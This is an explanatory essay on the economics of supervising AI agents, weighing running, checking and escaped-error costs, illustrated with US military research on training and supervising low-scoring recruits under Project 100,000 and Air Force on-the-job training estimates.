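# When supervising a cheap AI agent costs more than its work is worth

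## How a worker who costs nothing can still lose money

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and delivers a result, such as a reply to a customer, a reconciled account, or a change to a computer program. Agents are cheap to run and getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running language models, estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling roughly five- to tenfold a year. For a short office task, the running cost can be trivial compared with the pay of the person who asked for the work.

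Someone still has to tell the agent what the job is, wait for the draft, read it and correct it. Any errors they miss reach a customer, a colleague or a payment run, and somebody then has to spend time dealing with them. So an agent that costs nothing to run can still lose money. Whether it does depends on a few quantities that price lists omit and benchmark scores mostly leave out.

Employers faced this problem with people long before software. The United States military studied it at unusual length because for decades it had to decide whether recruits who needed more training and closer supervision were worth enlisting.

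### The sum

For a single task, the net value of using an agent is the worth of the output that somebody actually uses, minus the running cost, minus the cost of supervision, minus the cost of the errors that get through. Write *v* for the worth of the output, *r* for the running cost, *S* for the minutes of supervision, *w* for the supervisor's wage per minute, *e* for the average number of errors that get through per task, and *c* for what each of those errors costs. Then

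net value = *v* − *r* − *wS* − *ec*

The first term counts only work the supervisor uses, so a discarded draft is worth nothing, but the minutes spent on it still count as a cost. Supervision cost covers all the human time spent instructing the agent, waiting for it, and checking and repairing its work. Pricing that time at the supervisor's wage is a convenient approximation. If a senior specialist does the checking, the real loss is the work the specialist would otherwise have produced, which may be worth much more than the wage.

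A positive net value does not settle the matter, because the money and time could go elsewhere. The comparison is with the best alternative: a person doing the task unaided, an ordinary piece of software, or nobody doing it at all. That last alternative deserves more attention than it gets, since cheap agents tempt people to order work that they would never have paid a colleague to do. Where the alternative is the same person working alone, taking *T* minutes and letting through *e*₀ errors per task, and both routes end in output of the same worth, *v* drops out and the agent comes out ahead when

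*w*(*T* − *S*) − *r* > (*e* − *e*₀)*c*

In words, the wages saved, less the running cost, must exceed the cost of the extra errors.

People often leave out the right-hand side. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this the "stopwatch view", which times the task with and without the tool and subtracts. Lijo argues for a "ledger view", which compares the two whole workflows, each followed until somebody uses the output. The title comes from the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once, saved 44 seconds, and lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

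In Lijo's illustration, two analysts each have to prepare a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. Both get the same draft from a model. One checks it against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the look of the draft, skips the check and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst has saved 28 minutes but passed on two wrong figures, so skipping the check saved time overall only if each wrong figure takes up less than 14 minutes of somebody's time.

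Whether an unchecked AI brief seems worthwhile depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a wrong figure takes 30 minutes to sort out and a brief written by hand would have been correct. The unchecked brief then takes 66 minutes in all, the handmade one 90 and the checked one 34. Using the tool without checking saves 24 minutes over writing by hand, but takes 32 minutes longer than using it and checking. A manager who compares only "with AI" and "without AI" would conclude that there is no problem.

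### Four quantities behind the sum

A defect, in Lijo's usage, is any fault that would make the person who ordered the work return it, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation. The **error rate**, *q*, is the share of the agent's drafts that contain a defect before anyone checks them. An **escaped defect** is one that remains in work delivered for use. If a fifth of drafts are defective and the checker catches and repairs three quarters of those, 5 per cent of the finished work contains an escaped defect.

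The **downstream cost**, *c*, is the time in minutes, or the money, that an escaped defect takes from whoever has to deal with it. That person is often not the agent's user, which is one reason the cost is missing from accounts of time saved. A team can record a real drop in its own hours while another department's hours rise.

The fourth and least noticed quantity is **search time**, which Lijo writes as κ (kappa). It is the average time a checker needs to find a defect when there is one. It measures how hard the work is to verify, and it can vary greatly between drafts with the same error rate. If a draft gives a payment date with a link to the matching line in the accounts, the checker can confirm the date in a moment. Without the link, the checker may have to look through a purchase order, a delivery note and a bank record.

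Finding errors takes a long time because the checker does not know which drafts are defective. If 10 per cent of drafts contain errors, nine checks in ten are of work that was fine. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh compares the job to supervising a very fast and polished intern. This intern's good and bad work sound equally confident, so the supervisor gets few clues about where to look. Feigh traces the situation to a problem the engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which automation takes over practical authority for the work while a person remains responsible for it. A supervisor who is responsible for the result therefore has to keep checking.

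### An invoice query

For example, a supplier writes to ask why a company has not paid an invoice in full. A clerk can look into it and write the answer alone, or an agent can draft the answer for the clerk to check. The figures in this example are invented, though Lijo also uses the last two to illustrate a model of checking.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Clerk working alone: time per answer | 30 minutes |
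| Clerk working alone: answers with an escaped defect | 1 per cent |
| Agent: running cost | nothing |
| Agent: clerk's time to instruct it and wait | 6 minutes |
| Agent: error rate (drafts with a defect) | 10 per cent |
| Repairing a defect that the clerk finds | 10 minutes |
| Downstream cost of a defect that escapes | 600 minutes |

Six hundred minutes, or ten hours, is a lot for one bad answer, but it is plausible if the answer promises a payment the company does not owe and people in two firms have to trace the promise, withdraw it and correct the books. The downstream cost is the same whether the clerk or the agent made the mistake.

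The table leaves out the time the clerk spends checking each draft. The clerk needs 30 minutes to do the task unaided and six to instruct the agent and wait, which leaves 24 minutes for checking and repair. How much checking is sensible, and how many errors remain afterwards, will depend on how hard the drafts are to check. Accountants already know the general problem. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (Gaetano, 2026) told them that verification was reducing the time they saved.

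### Agents at the end of 2026

An error rate of 10 per cent may seem too high for current agents, which do much harder things than answer invoice queries. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long the tasks they can finish would take a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on METR's November 2026 figures, the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

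Results are weaker where the work calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried models on jobs its own employees do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the same standard as those employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two named in the title, and none met the employee standard.

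Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, so the 65 per cent will not carry over to an accounts department. It also does not mean that the models saved 65 per cent of anybody's time, because work that meets two thirds of its requirements may be nearly finished or nearly useless, depending on how long a person needs to find and supply the missing third.

Cheaper drafts don't take less time to review. Lijo takes an example from GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI assembled to compare models with experts. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review somebody else's attempt. GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced a draft in about four and a half minutes. A newer model might produce a better draft instantly, but the added speed would save only those four and a half minutes. As long as an expert reviews every output at the same pace,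 review will take more than a quarter of the time the expert would need to do the task, however good the model becomes.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on this asymmetry. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result has a floor set by human time and experience. People can therefore afford to check a shrinking share of what agents can do. The paper also suggests that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to catch on because users can judge them in seconds.

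The argument is weaker in fields where software can do some of the checking. A test suite can catch many faults in a program without anyone reading the code, and Newsroom America notes that training has brought large gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. Automatic checking both makes agents better at a task and makes them cheap to supervise, so the work they do worst tends to take the longest to check.

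Even in software, reviewers' attention can run short. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where the volume of code changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. In the simulated teams of people and agents in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), the cost of escaped bugs drove total cost more than anything else. That ranking depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it is plausible, and the agent's price is well down the list.

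### Why the military had to do the same sum

After the United States ended conscription in 1973, the armed services had to compete with civilian employers and colleges for recruits. Recruits with high test scores cost more to attract. Everyone agreed they were desirable, but nobody could show how many a unit needed. The National Research Council's *Modeling Cost and Performance for Military Enlistment* (1994) gives the planners' question as "How much quality can we afford?" and reports that the unofficial answer had been that more was always better.

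The armed services had been judging recruits by their aptitude scores without having established how those scores related to performance on the job. In 1980 the Department of Defense told Congress that a scoring error had been inflating the results of weaker applicants since 1976, and that the services had enlisted about 250,000 people whom they would normally have turned away. The error prompted the department to begin a research project that ran into the 1990s. It gave performance tests to more than 15,000 serving troops and weighed the results against the costs of recruiting, training and losing people. Separately, the research organisation RAND surveyed supervisors about how much of their working time new recruits took up.

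A company that chooses an agent by its benchmark score is in roughly the same position as the military services before 1980. It knows something about the quality of what it is buying but little about how much output will remain after accounting for supervision. The military's methods are useful for that reason, but the comparison applies only to the accounting. Recruits had careers and claims of their own, and decisions about whom to enlist changed their lives as well as their units' output.

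Most of this research sorts recruits by their scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). The score combines four parts of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), the longer test that applicants take: arithmetic reasoning, mathematics knowledge, paragraph comprehension and word knowledge. It is a percentile, so a score of 20 means that the applicant did as well as or better than 20 per cent of a reference group, not that they got 20 per cent of the questions right. According to the official ASVAB site, the current reference group is a national sample of people aged 18 to 23 who took the tests in 1997. The site divides the scores as follows.

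| AFQT category | Percentile score | Subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
| I (highest) | 93 to 99 | none |
| II | 65 to 92 | none |
| III | 31 to 64 | IIIA (50 to 64), IIIB (31 to 49) |
| IV | 10 to 30 | IVA (21 to 30), IVB (16 to 20), IVC (10 to 15) |
| V (lowest) | 1 to 9 | none |

The boundaries have stayed the same, but the reference group has changed. Until a new national sample in 1980, the services compared scores with data from the Second World War, so a 20 from the 1960s and a 20 from today do not represent quite the same level of skill. By the time of the National Research Council's report, the law barred people in Category V from enlisting and limited Category IV to a fifth of each year's recruits.

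The question of supervision arose most sharply with Category IV recruits, above all under Project 100,000, which admitted men with low scores from 1966 to 1971. In *Reassessing Project 100,000*, a review of research on the programme, Warne (2026) quotes two researchers who in 1976 advised placing such men in jobs that "permitted extensive supervision". Most of the men earned satisfactory ratings from their supervisors, but those ratings described the men's work and did not count the hours spent supervising it.

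## What the military learned from recruits with low test scores

Project 100,000 ran from October 1966 to December 1971 and brought 341,127 men into the US armed forces. Of these, 91 per cent entered under lowered aptitude test standards and 9 per cent under relaxed medical rules. The project was named after the number of newly eligible men that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted the services to take each year.

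McNamara's stated aim was to reduce poverty. A presidential task force had reported in January 1964 that more than a third of young men did not qualify for military service, and that these men came disproportionately from poor and badly educated backgrounds. McNamara thought the tests underrated them and that military training would give them skills useful in civilian life. Congress had refused to pay for an earlier scheme of remedial teaching and minor medical treatment. Warne explains that lowering the entry standards needed no vote, and that the services could teach the men using their existing training budgets.

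The services had a more practical interest in the project because they expected to have to lower their standards again in the next large war. They had done so in the Second World War and the Korean War, when they took in more low-scoring men than they did under Project 100,000. Many senior officers still opposed the project, and in 1967 the Department of Defense set each service a quota.

The men were 20 years old on average. About 37 per cent were Black, compared with 11 per cent of all Americans, and nearly half had been unemployed when they joined. Half read at or below sixth-grade level (about age 11 or 12). Most of those who entered under the new test standards had scored near the bottom of Category IV, with 62 per cent between the 10th and 15th percentiles and another 32 per cent between the 16th and 20th. More than half of the men volunteered, though some did so because they expected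 to be drafted anyway.

### Results against comparison groups

The department lowered the standard for getting in but not for passing. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Project One Hundred Thousand* (1968), the men trained alongside everyone else and got any special assistance they needed as part of normal training. Warne gives the following results, mostly from the department's own reports.

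| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Passed job training, of those who passed basic | 90% | 96% |
| Repeated part of basic training | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Minor punishment without a trial, in 22 to 24 months | 13.4% | 8.2% |
| Court martial, in 22 to 24 months | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Early discharge to June 1969, range across the services | 3.7% to 11.1% | 2.0% to 4.4% |
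| Pay grade E-4 or higher after 19 to 24 months | 66.7% | 81.6% |

On these figures, about 85 of every 100 Project 100,000 men passed both basic training and their first job course, compared with about 94 of every 100 in the comparison group. When a man failed a job course, the services usually trained him for a different job.

Project 100,000's results got worse towards the end. Between July 1969 and June 1970 the failure rate in basic training was 12.4 per cent, against 4.4 per cent for the comparison group, and the Marine Corps discharged 37.8 per cent of its Project 100,000 men early. Some of the decline reflects policy, because the forces needed fewer people by then and officers who could choose whom to discharge often let Category IV men go first. In the Navy only 13 per cent of the project's men had reached E-4, against 70 per cent of the comparison group, partly because the Navy trained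 most of the project's men on the job instead of in a formal school, and men trained that way took longer to qualify for promotion.

The men in the project also had less schooling than other recruits, and many came from poor homes. Because the military did not assign them at random, the gaps in the table cannot be attributed to test scores alone.

Men with low test scores were three and a half times as likely as other recruits to repeat part of basic training, which is the clearest sign of extra work for instructors. *Don't Dumb Down the Army*, a 2006 New York Times article by the political scientist Kelly Greenhill, gives a broader measure. It reports that between 9 and 22 per cent of the men needed remedial training, compared with 1 to 3 per cent of higher-scoring recruits in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Pass rates alone cannot show how much extra work instructors did, because the services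 kept the passing standard fixed and varied the amount of help.

### Thirty men in aircraft repair

The Navy tested how far extra help could go by putting 30 Project 100,000 men through a sequence of three courses in airframe repair. Warne puts their IQs between 85 and 90, higher than those of most men in the project. The Navy thought the trade suitable because the last course was largely practical, and it expected added support to get the men through the more abstract material in the earlier courses.

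A third of the men had to repeat the most basic course, and more than 85 per cent had to repeat each of the other two. Six men still failed the last course, so 20 per cent failed the sequence, compared with 1.2 per cent of trainees normally.

Thirty men taking three courses each would fill 90 course places, and the repeats added at least 62 more for the instructors to teach. Since 24 men qualified, each qualified repairer took up a little over six course places, compared with three for an ordinary trainee who repeated nothing. This rough calculation treats all three courses as equally long. Including the extra coaching would make the difference larger, while including any repeats by ordinary trainees would make it smaller.

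The extra teaching narrowed the gap more in some kinds of work than in others. On some tests of job knowledge, the men averaged more than two standard deviations below the usual trainees, who had an average IQ of about 110. On practical tasks such as metalworking, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant. After the men had spent seven months in aircraft maintenance jobs, their supervisors rated them about 0.8 of a standard deviation lower than their colleagues. That estimate is imprecise because there were so few men, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

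### Four Army jobs

A larger study for the Army, described in *Marginal Manpower* (Taylor and Vineberg, 1971), looked at men already working as vehicle repairmen, supply clerks, tank crewmen and cooks. The researchers watched the men do job tasks and scored them objectively, tested their job knowledge, and collected supervisors' ratings. They then compared men in Category IV with men in Categories I to III who had similar amounts of experience.

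Warne considers these the best data on job performance from the period. In all four jobs, the higher-scoring men did better on the hands-on tasks just after training. That gap took at least five years in the job to close among tank crewmen and cooks, and it never closed among repairmen and supply clerks. The gap in job knowledge persisted in all four jobs, so a man who had mastered the routine could still be at a disadvantage when something unusual happened.

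The study compared different men at different stages of their service rather than following the same men over time. If the weakest performers had left early, experience would have looked more valuable than it was. The researchers checked and thought departures were unlikely to explain the pattern.

Most Project 100,000 men left years before the five-year mark, when the cooks and tank crewmen caught up. Their tours lasted 18 to 24 months, and the services had not lowered the standards for re-enlisting. In the Army, 32 per cent of the men were eligible to re-enlist and a quarter of those did, or 8 per cent of the total.

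### Why supervisors were satisfied

Supervisors in the four-jobs study still rated most men satisfactory, whatever their test scores. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense report, more than 90 per cent of the Army's first Project 100,000 men had "excellent" ratings for conduct and efficiency after an average of about 16 months.

Part of the explanation is that a rating of "satisfactory" means only that a man's work was good enough, while a hands-on test shows how much better one man did than another. Two cooks can both be satisfactory even though one is slower and makes more mistakes. The ratings also left out the help a man received, so a job could count as satisfactory even if a sergeant had corrected it step by step.

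Official ratings also have consequences for the person rated, which gives supervisors a reason to be generous. In *A Comparison of the Job Performance and Attitudes of Category IVs* (1976), the Navy psychologist Charles Cory compared official marks with research ratings that had no such consequences. The data, which a team of petty officers collected in 1969, covered 778 Category IV sailors and 562 higher-scoring sailors in 16 occupations. The Category IV men averaged "effective" or better on their official marks in 15 occupations, but averaged in the lower half of the research scale in 13. The higher-scoring men also did worse on the research rating, averaging in the lower half in five occupations. Cory thought the research ratings were probably closer to the truth, because concerns about promotion, motivation and morale distort official marks.

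Results from Army basic training show a similar contrast. *Aptitude Level and the Acquisition of Skills and Knowledges* (Fox, Taylor and Caylor, 1969) followed recruits with low, middling and very high AFQT scores. Company commanders' evaluations were unrelated to those scores: 48 per cent of the low group, 58 per cent of the middle group and 51 per cent of the high group were rated above the median. On a written test of military conduct and general subjects, the figures were 23, 68 and 80 per cent. When the recruits rated one another's leadership potential, they were 28, 48 and 77 per cent. The commanders' evaluations were a poor guide to which men had learned the material, though they need not have been wrong, because commanders were judging soldierly qualities that an aptitude test may not measure.

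Political pressure may also have led supervisors to rate weak performers too highly. In *Low-Aptitude Men in the Military* (1991), Laurence and Ramsberger suspected that the department had monitored the project to prove McNamara and President Johnson right. Warne takes the possibility seriously but points out that many of the military's own reports were unflattering, including those on airframe repair and the four jobs.

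### How much help the men needed

None of these ratings quantify supervision. The most precise counts of the help recruits received come from the Army laboratory at Fort Ord, California. In 1967, Fox and colleagues taught military tasks there to 183 recruits, usually within three days after they joined. The low group had AFQT scores from 10 to 21, the middle group from 45 to 55 and the high group from 90 to 99. Each man learned with an instructor beside him. The researchers designed the lessons, regardless of cost, to give the low group the best possible chance.

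In one task, recruits used a training panel with about 100 electrical contacts to practice preparing a guided missile for launch. Each recruit followed a written checklist and had seven seconds to touch the right contact for each of the 34 steps. If he ran out of time, an arrow pointed to the contact and the instructor read out a standard prompt. Training ended when he completed the sequence with fewer than five prompts or had tried it 15 times.

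| Group | Prompts needed, on average | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| High (AFQT 90 to 99) | 22.9 | 11.3 minutes |
| Middle (AFQT 45 to 55) | 42.9 | 18.4 minutes |
| Low (AFQT 10 to 21) | 133.0 | at least four times the high group's |

In measuring supervision, the instructor's time matters more than the prompts, which took seconds each. An instructor had to be in the room for at least 45 minutes with a typical man from the low group, compared with 11 minutes for a man from the high group. These figures understate the difference, because about a quarter of the low group had not reached the standard when training stopped after 15 attempts.

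The New York Times article reports that Project 100,000 men needed up to four times as much training time and six times as much prompting as their higher-scoring counterparts. Those are also the largest ratios in the summary by Fox and colleagues, which compares the low group with men who scored in the top tenth on the test. Few units could have filled a vacancy with someone from the top tenth. Compared with recruits of average aptitude, the low group still needed about three times as many prompts on the missile task.

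The need for help also depended on the task and the recruit. When recruits learned to take a rifle apart, the low group needed 12.2 prompts on average and the high group 5.4. Most of these came in the first three attempts, and nobody needed any after the fifth. On the missile task, 29 per cent of the low group had reached the standard by the seventh attempt, about as quickly as some of the slower men in the high group. Plotting the positions of aircraft was harder. After one lesson, three quarters of the high group could do it, but fewer than a tenth of the low group could, and a quarter of the low group still could not after ten lessons. An average for all low-scoring recruits therefore hides the tasks that needed little supervision and the men who learned quickly.

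Some of the burden fell on other trainees. Fox and colleagues noted that Army instructors normally taught men of every aptitude together and set the pace for the slowest to limit failures. Faster learners sat through repetition they did not need. This wasted their time, but nobody would record that time as supervision.

The laboratory measured the first hours of learning, before the men had jobs. The best evidence on supervision at work is from Cory, whose questionnaire asked supervisors how much supervision each sailor needed. A score of 2 meant "quite a bit", 3 "a moderate amount" and 4 "very little". In the 16 occupations combined, Category IV men needed more supervision than their colleagues, but in most occupations the difference was small. Among boatswain's mates, the largest group, Category IV men averaged 2.93 and their colleagues 3.11. The gap was larger among boiler technicians,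 at 2.59 and 3.37, and larger still among quartermasters and signalmen, at 2.12 and 3.18, though that last comparison included only 19 men.

In nine occupations, including storekeeper, cook and electrician's mate, Category IV sailors did not differ significantly from other sailors on any measure of performance. Cory recommended using selected Category IV men to fill shortages in those jobs, and keeping Category IV men out of the boiler, machinery repair and signalling jobs unless they were exceptionally well qualified.

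These results are probably too favourable to represent all of Category IV. Some 80 to 85 per cent of such men never advanced beyond apprentice level in the Navy, so the men in the sample were already a selected group. The scale is also a weak measure of cost because it ranks men by how much supervision they needed but doesn't record hours, and one supervisor's "moderate amount" may have been another's "quite a bit".

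Ratliff and Earles advised placing low-scoring men in jobs with extensive supervision, in an annotated bibliography of other people's work. The advice implies that supervisors could spare the time. Research on Project 100,000 describes the burden of supervision much more often than it measures it. Fox and colleagues counted prompts and minutes in a laboratory, and Cory collected opinions about sailors at work, but neither timed a supervisor on the job.

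McNamara made such a measurement harder by ordering the services not to tell commanders which men had entered under the project. This gave the men some protection from prejudice, but it also meant that a unit could not add up the time it spent on them. The order also makes the anecdotes less reliable. *The Impact of Project 100,000 on the Marine Corps* (Dawson, 1995) drew on interviews with officers who had commanded Marines in Vietnam, but according to Warne, none could say for certain that any particular man had come from the project. Officers could easily have attributed a poor performer to Project 100,000 when he had met the normal standard, and overlooked project men who did well.

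### Whether the project failed

Critics judge the project by its promises and by what happened to the men. The New York Times article calls it "a failed experiment" that distracted the military and did the recruits little good. Laurence and Ramsberger surveyed veterans of the project in 1986 and 1987 and found that 16 per cent were unemployed, compared with 3 per cent of similar men who had never served. Those in full-time work earned 28 per cent less per hour than their civilian counterparts. A 1974 follow-up had found the veterans earning somewhat more than comparable civilians. Neither study can show whether military service caused these differences, but the later one does not support McNamara's hope that service would lift the men out of poverty. Even so, half of the veterans said that their service had helped them in life, and 14 per cent said that it had harmed them.

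The most serious charge is that the project sent vulnerable men to die. Gregory's book *McNamara's Folly* (2015) puts the deaths at 5,478, a figure from an unnamed insider that Warne could not verify. The New York Times article states that project men who joined the Marines in 1968 were two and a half times as likely to die in combat as higher-scoring Marines. A military study from the time found a much smaller difference, which was not statistically significant. In that study, 4.8 per cent of one group of project Marines had died, compared with 4.2 per cent of a sample of other Marines who joined at about the same time. Warne regards the question as unresolved, but the records do establish that the Marine Corps assigned 80 per cent of its project men to combat jobs.

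Sympathetic writers point out that a large majority of the men completed their service. Sticht, co-author of *Cast-Off Youth* (1987), is the best known. He and his colleagues reported that 8,262 project men were still in uniform in 1983, and that almost a fifth had reached ranks in which they supervised dozens or hundreds of others. The men still serving were under 3 per cent of the original intake, but the services had barred many others from staying.

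Dawson, a Marine captain, defends the project on different grounds. He accepts that the men placed an extra burden on training, because they were more likely to need additional instruction or to fail, and each failure wasted what the Marine Corps had already spent. But he argues that the Corps would have borne nearly all of this burden without Project 100,000, because the war had made better-qualified volunteers scarce. By late 1967 it was regularly taking more low-scoring men than its quota required. He also denies that the project caused the Corps' disciplinary troubles, which were probably at their worst in 1974 or 1975, after the last project men had been discharged or had re-enlisted.

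Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the project men with. A typical project man cost more to train than a recruit of average aptitude and did somewhat less well. But he may have been a good bargain compared with an empty post, or with the equally low-scoring man the Corps would have accepted anyway. Dawson's comparison makes more sense for a recruiting officer who had to work with the men available than for McNamara. As Warne observes, the government could instead have ended draft deferments for students and fathers, or called up reservists.

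### The claim about an IQ of 83

Warne reviewed dozens of the US military's own reports and describes no finding that people with an IQ below about 83 were a net loss in every job. People often repeat this claim about the military, usually without a reference, and its origin is unclear.

The number may come from two real figures. The median IQ of men in Project 100,000 was 83, and the legal minimum for service was the 10th percentile of the AFQT. If IQs are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, at an IQ of about 81. Congress set the legal minimum before the project began, so it cannot have been based on the project's results.

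Gregory's book makes the men seem less able than they were because of a mistake in converting test scores to IQ. It gives the lowest IQ in Category IV as 71, which is ten points too low. An IQ of 71 is at roughly the 3rd percentile of the population, but the category actually starts at the 10th. Warne advises reading much of Gregory's analysis with that error in mind.

If the median was 83, about half the men had an IQ of 83 or less. Yet nearly 95 per cent of the whole group passed basic training, most passed their job training, and most went on to serve satisfactorily in fairly simple jobs. This is evidence against the idea that the military found such men useless everywhere. But fewer than 4 per cent of those who entered under the new test standards had an IQ of 80 or below, so we can learn little from the project about people who score much lower.

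Satisfactory service does not prove a net gain either, because it does not account for supervisors' time. A net loss is most plausible when the trade is demanding and the tour is short. It seems less likely in simpler jobs, since the Category IV storekeepers in Cory's study needed no more supervision than their colleagues. But they were a small, selected group, and most had IQs above 83. Establishing a net loss or gain would have required measuring what the men produced and subtracting the work their supervisors missed while helping them.

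## How the military measured output net of supervision

Nobody measured output net of supervision for the men of Project 100,000, but within a few years researchers had a reason to measure it for recruits in general. The armed services knew the cost of their technical schools from the schools' budgets, but not the cost of finishing a recruit's training in his unit, where experienced men stopped their own work to teach him. Gay and Nelson (1974), in *Cost and Efficiency in Military Specialty Training*, warned that cutting the schools could appear to save money but raise the total cost, because the units would have to do more of the teaching.

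Earlier studies had estimated the hours that supervisors spent on trainees. A study of Navy seamen assumed 5 per cent of a supervisor's time, and one of Air Force communications operators asked supervisors how long they spent teaching each of 19 skills. Gay (1974), in *Estimating the Cost of On-the-Job Training in Military Occupations*, decided against counting hours because detailed records for every trainee would have cost too much, and because hours are a poor guide to lost output if supervisors do most of their teaching when there is little else to do.

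### Two dates and a straight line

Gay instead asked each supervisor for two dates. The first was when the value of the trainee's output had caught up with the value of the work others lost by instructing and supervising him. The second was when he would be a journeyman, a fully trained specialist able to do almost any job in the shop satisfactorily. A trainee's **net productivity** is his output minus the output his supervisors lose, expressed as a percentage of a journeyman's output. It is therefore zero at the first date and 100 per cent at the second.

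A supervisor can answer the first question without putting a figure on either quantity. A sergeant may have a fair idea of when a trainee stopped being a burden, even if he doesn't know how much the trainee produces or how many hours supervising him takes.

Between the two dates Gay drew a straight line, which he also extended back to the trainee's first day. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the two dates, in months after the trainee joined the unit, then until *t*₂

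net productivity at month *t* = (*t* − *t*₁) ÷ (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

After *t*₂ it stays at 100 per cent for the rest of the first enlistment.

Gay then converted the line into money by valuing a journeyman's output at the pay and allowances of a man starting his second enlistment. By then he is fully trained but has few people to supervise, and the military has chosen to keep him at that price. Each month's cost is the trainee's pay minus the value of his net output (his net productivity times the value of a journeyman's output). Gay added up these monthly costs until the trainee's net output covered his pay, which gave the total cost of training him on the job. Gay discounted later months at 8 per cent a year because money spent later costs less in today's terms, but the period is so short that other discount rates gave much the same answer.

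Second-term pay probably undervalues a journeyman, because to persuade one more man to re-enlist, the military had to raise pay for everyone who would have stayed anyway. Gay and Nelson calculated that, given how strongly re-enlistment responded to pay, the extra man cost about 1.4 times his own pay. Their estimate of the cost of training changed little with the value placed on a journeyman.

Some people objected that on-the-job training costs nothing in peacetime, because units have more men than they need and the supervisors would otherwise be idle. Gay replied that a peacetime force is kept in case of war, and it will be less capable when war comes if many of its men are only half trained. The objection is still partly right, because an hour of teaching on a quiet afternoon may displace very little work.

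### Why a trainee starts below zero

A trainee's net productivity can be negative even though he produces something almost from his first day. In an invented example from the accounts office, an experienced clerk answers 16 invoice queries in an eight-hour day. A trainee answers six, but takes up three and a half hours of the experienced clerk's time, in which she would have answered seven. With the trainee there, the office sends out 15 answers a day instead of 16. His net productivity is minus one answer a day, or about minus 6 per cent of an experienced clerk's output.

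A month later the trainee answers ten queries a day and takes up an hour and a half of his colleague's time, in which she could have answered three. He now adds seven answers a day, or 44 per cent. His net contribution has risen by eight answers, four because he works faster and four because he interrupts his colleague less. A manager who tracked only the trainee's output would miss half of the improvement, and would not see that he at first reduced the total number of answers.

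### The aircraft mechanics

Gay tried the method in the autumn of 1972 at Norton Air Force Base in California, on aircraft mechanics who had spent 12 weeks at technical school. He asked 36 supervisors to rate 117 named trainees, and 24 of them returned ratings for 81 trainees. On average, a trainee reached zero net productivity after 4.9 months and journeyman level after 16.8 months.

Recruits spent about five months in training and travel before joining the unit, so their first year of service included only seven months on the job. Gay compared his averages with those from a 1962 survey of the same trade, which appears to have counted only the trainees' own output.

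| Year of service | Gay: net of supervision | 1962 survey: trainee's own output |
|---|---|---|
| First, after joining the unit | −11.5% | 49% |
| Second | 59.2% | 77% |
| Third | 100% | 100% |
| Fourth | 100% | 100% |

A first-year mechanic therefore reduced the unit's output by a little over a tenth of a journeyman's output. On the straight line through the two average dates, his net output was about minus 41 per cent of a journeyman's on the day he arrived. The line averages about minus 12 per cent over the first seven months, which is consistent with the table, but about 66 per cent over the second year, where Gay prints 59.2. Averaging only up to the month when the trainee becomes a journeyman gives a figure close to Gay's.

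The two surveys are ten years apart and used different supervisors, so they may not be comparable. If they are, supervising a new mechanic used up about 60 per cent of a journeyman's output in the first seven months and less than 20 per cent in the following year. Gay concluded that most of the extra supervision comes early and that later learning comes mainly from practice. He suggested that planners estimating how many mechanics a base needed should leave out first-year men and count each second-year man as six tenths of a man.

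A mechanic whose net output had just passed zero still cost the Air Force more than he produced, because it also had to pay him. His pay and allowances were about $583 a month when he joined the unit. By Gay's figures, a journeyman's work was worth about $876 a month. In his first days, the mechanic cost the Air Force $583 in pay plus about $360 in lost work, at a monthly rate. His net output covered his pay only when it reached roughly 70 per cent of a journeyman's, about 13 months after he arrived. An AI agent with a negligible running cost has no pay to cover, so the relevant threshold is zero net output.

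### Test scores, schooling and practical tests

Gay estimated the cost of training each man, so he could examine which men cost more to train. He used the 64 trainees whose supervisors had each rated at least three men. Their on-the-job training cost $6,599 per man on average. Among men who were alike in the other respects he measured, an extra year of schooling was associated with a cost about 10 per cent lower, and ten more points on the Air Force's mechanical aptitude test with a cost about 6 per cent lower. When he used the AFQT instead of the mechanical test, ten more points were associated with a cost about 4 per cent lower.

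Gay and Nelson pointed out that a year of schooling was worth about 17 points on the mechanical test, so the Air Force could have accepted somewhat lower scores from men with more schooling. The sample cannot show how far schooling could make up for lower scores, because the Air Force admitted nobody to this occupation with a mechanical score below 50, and most of the men had finished high school.

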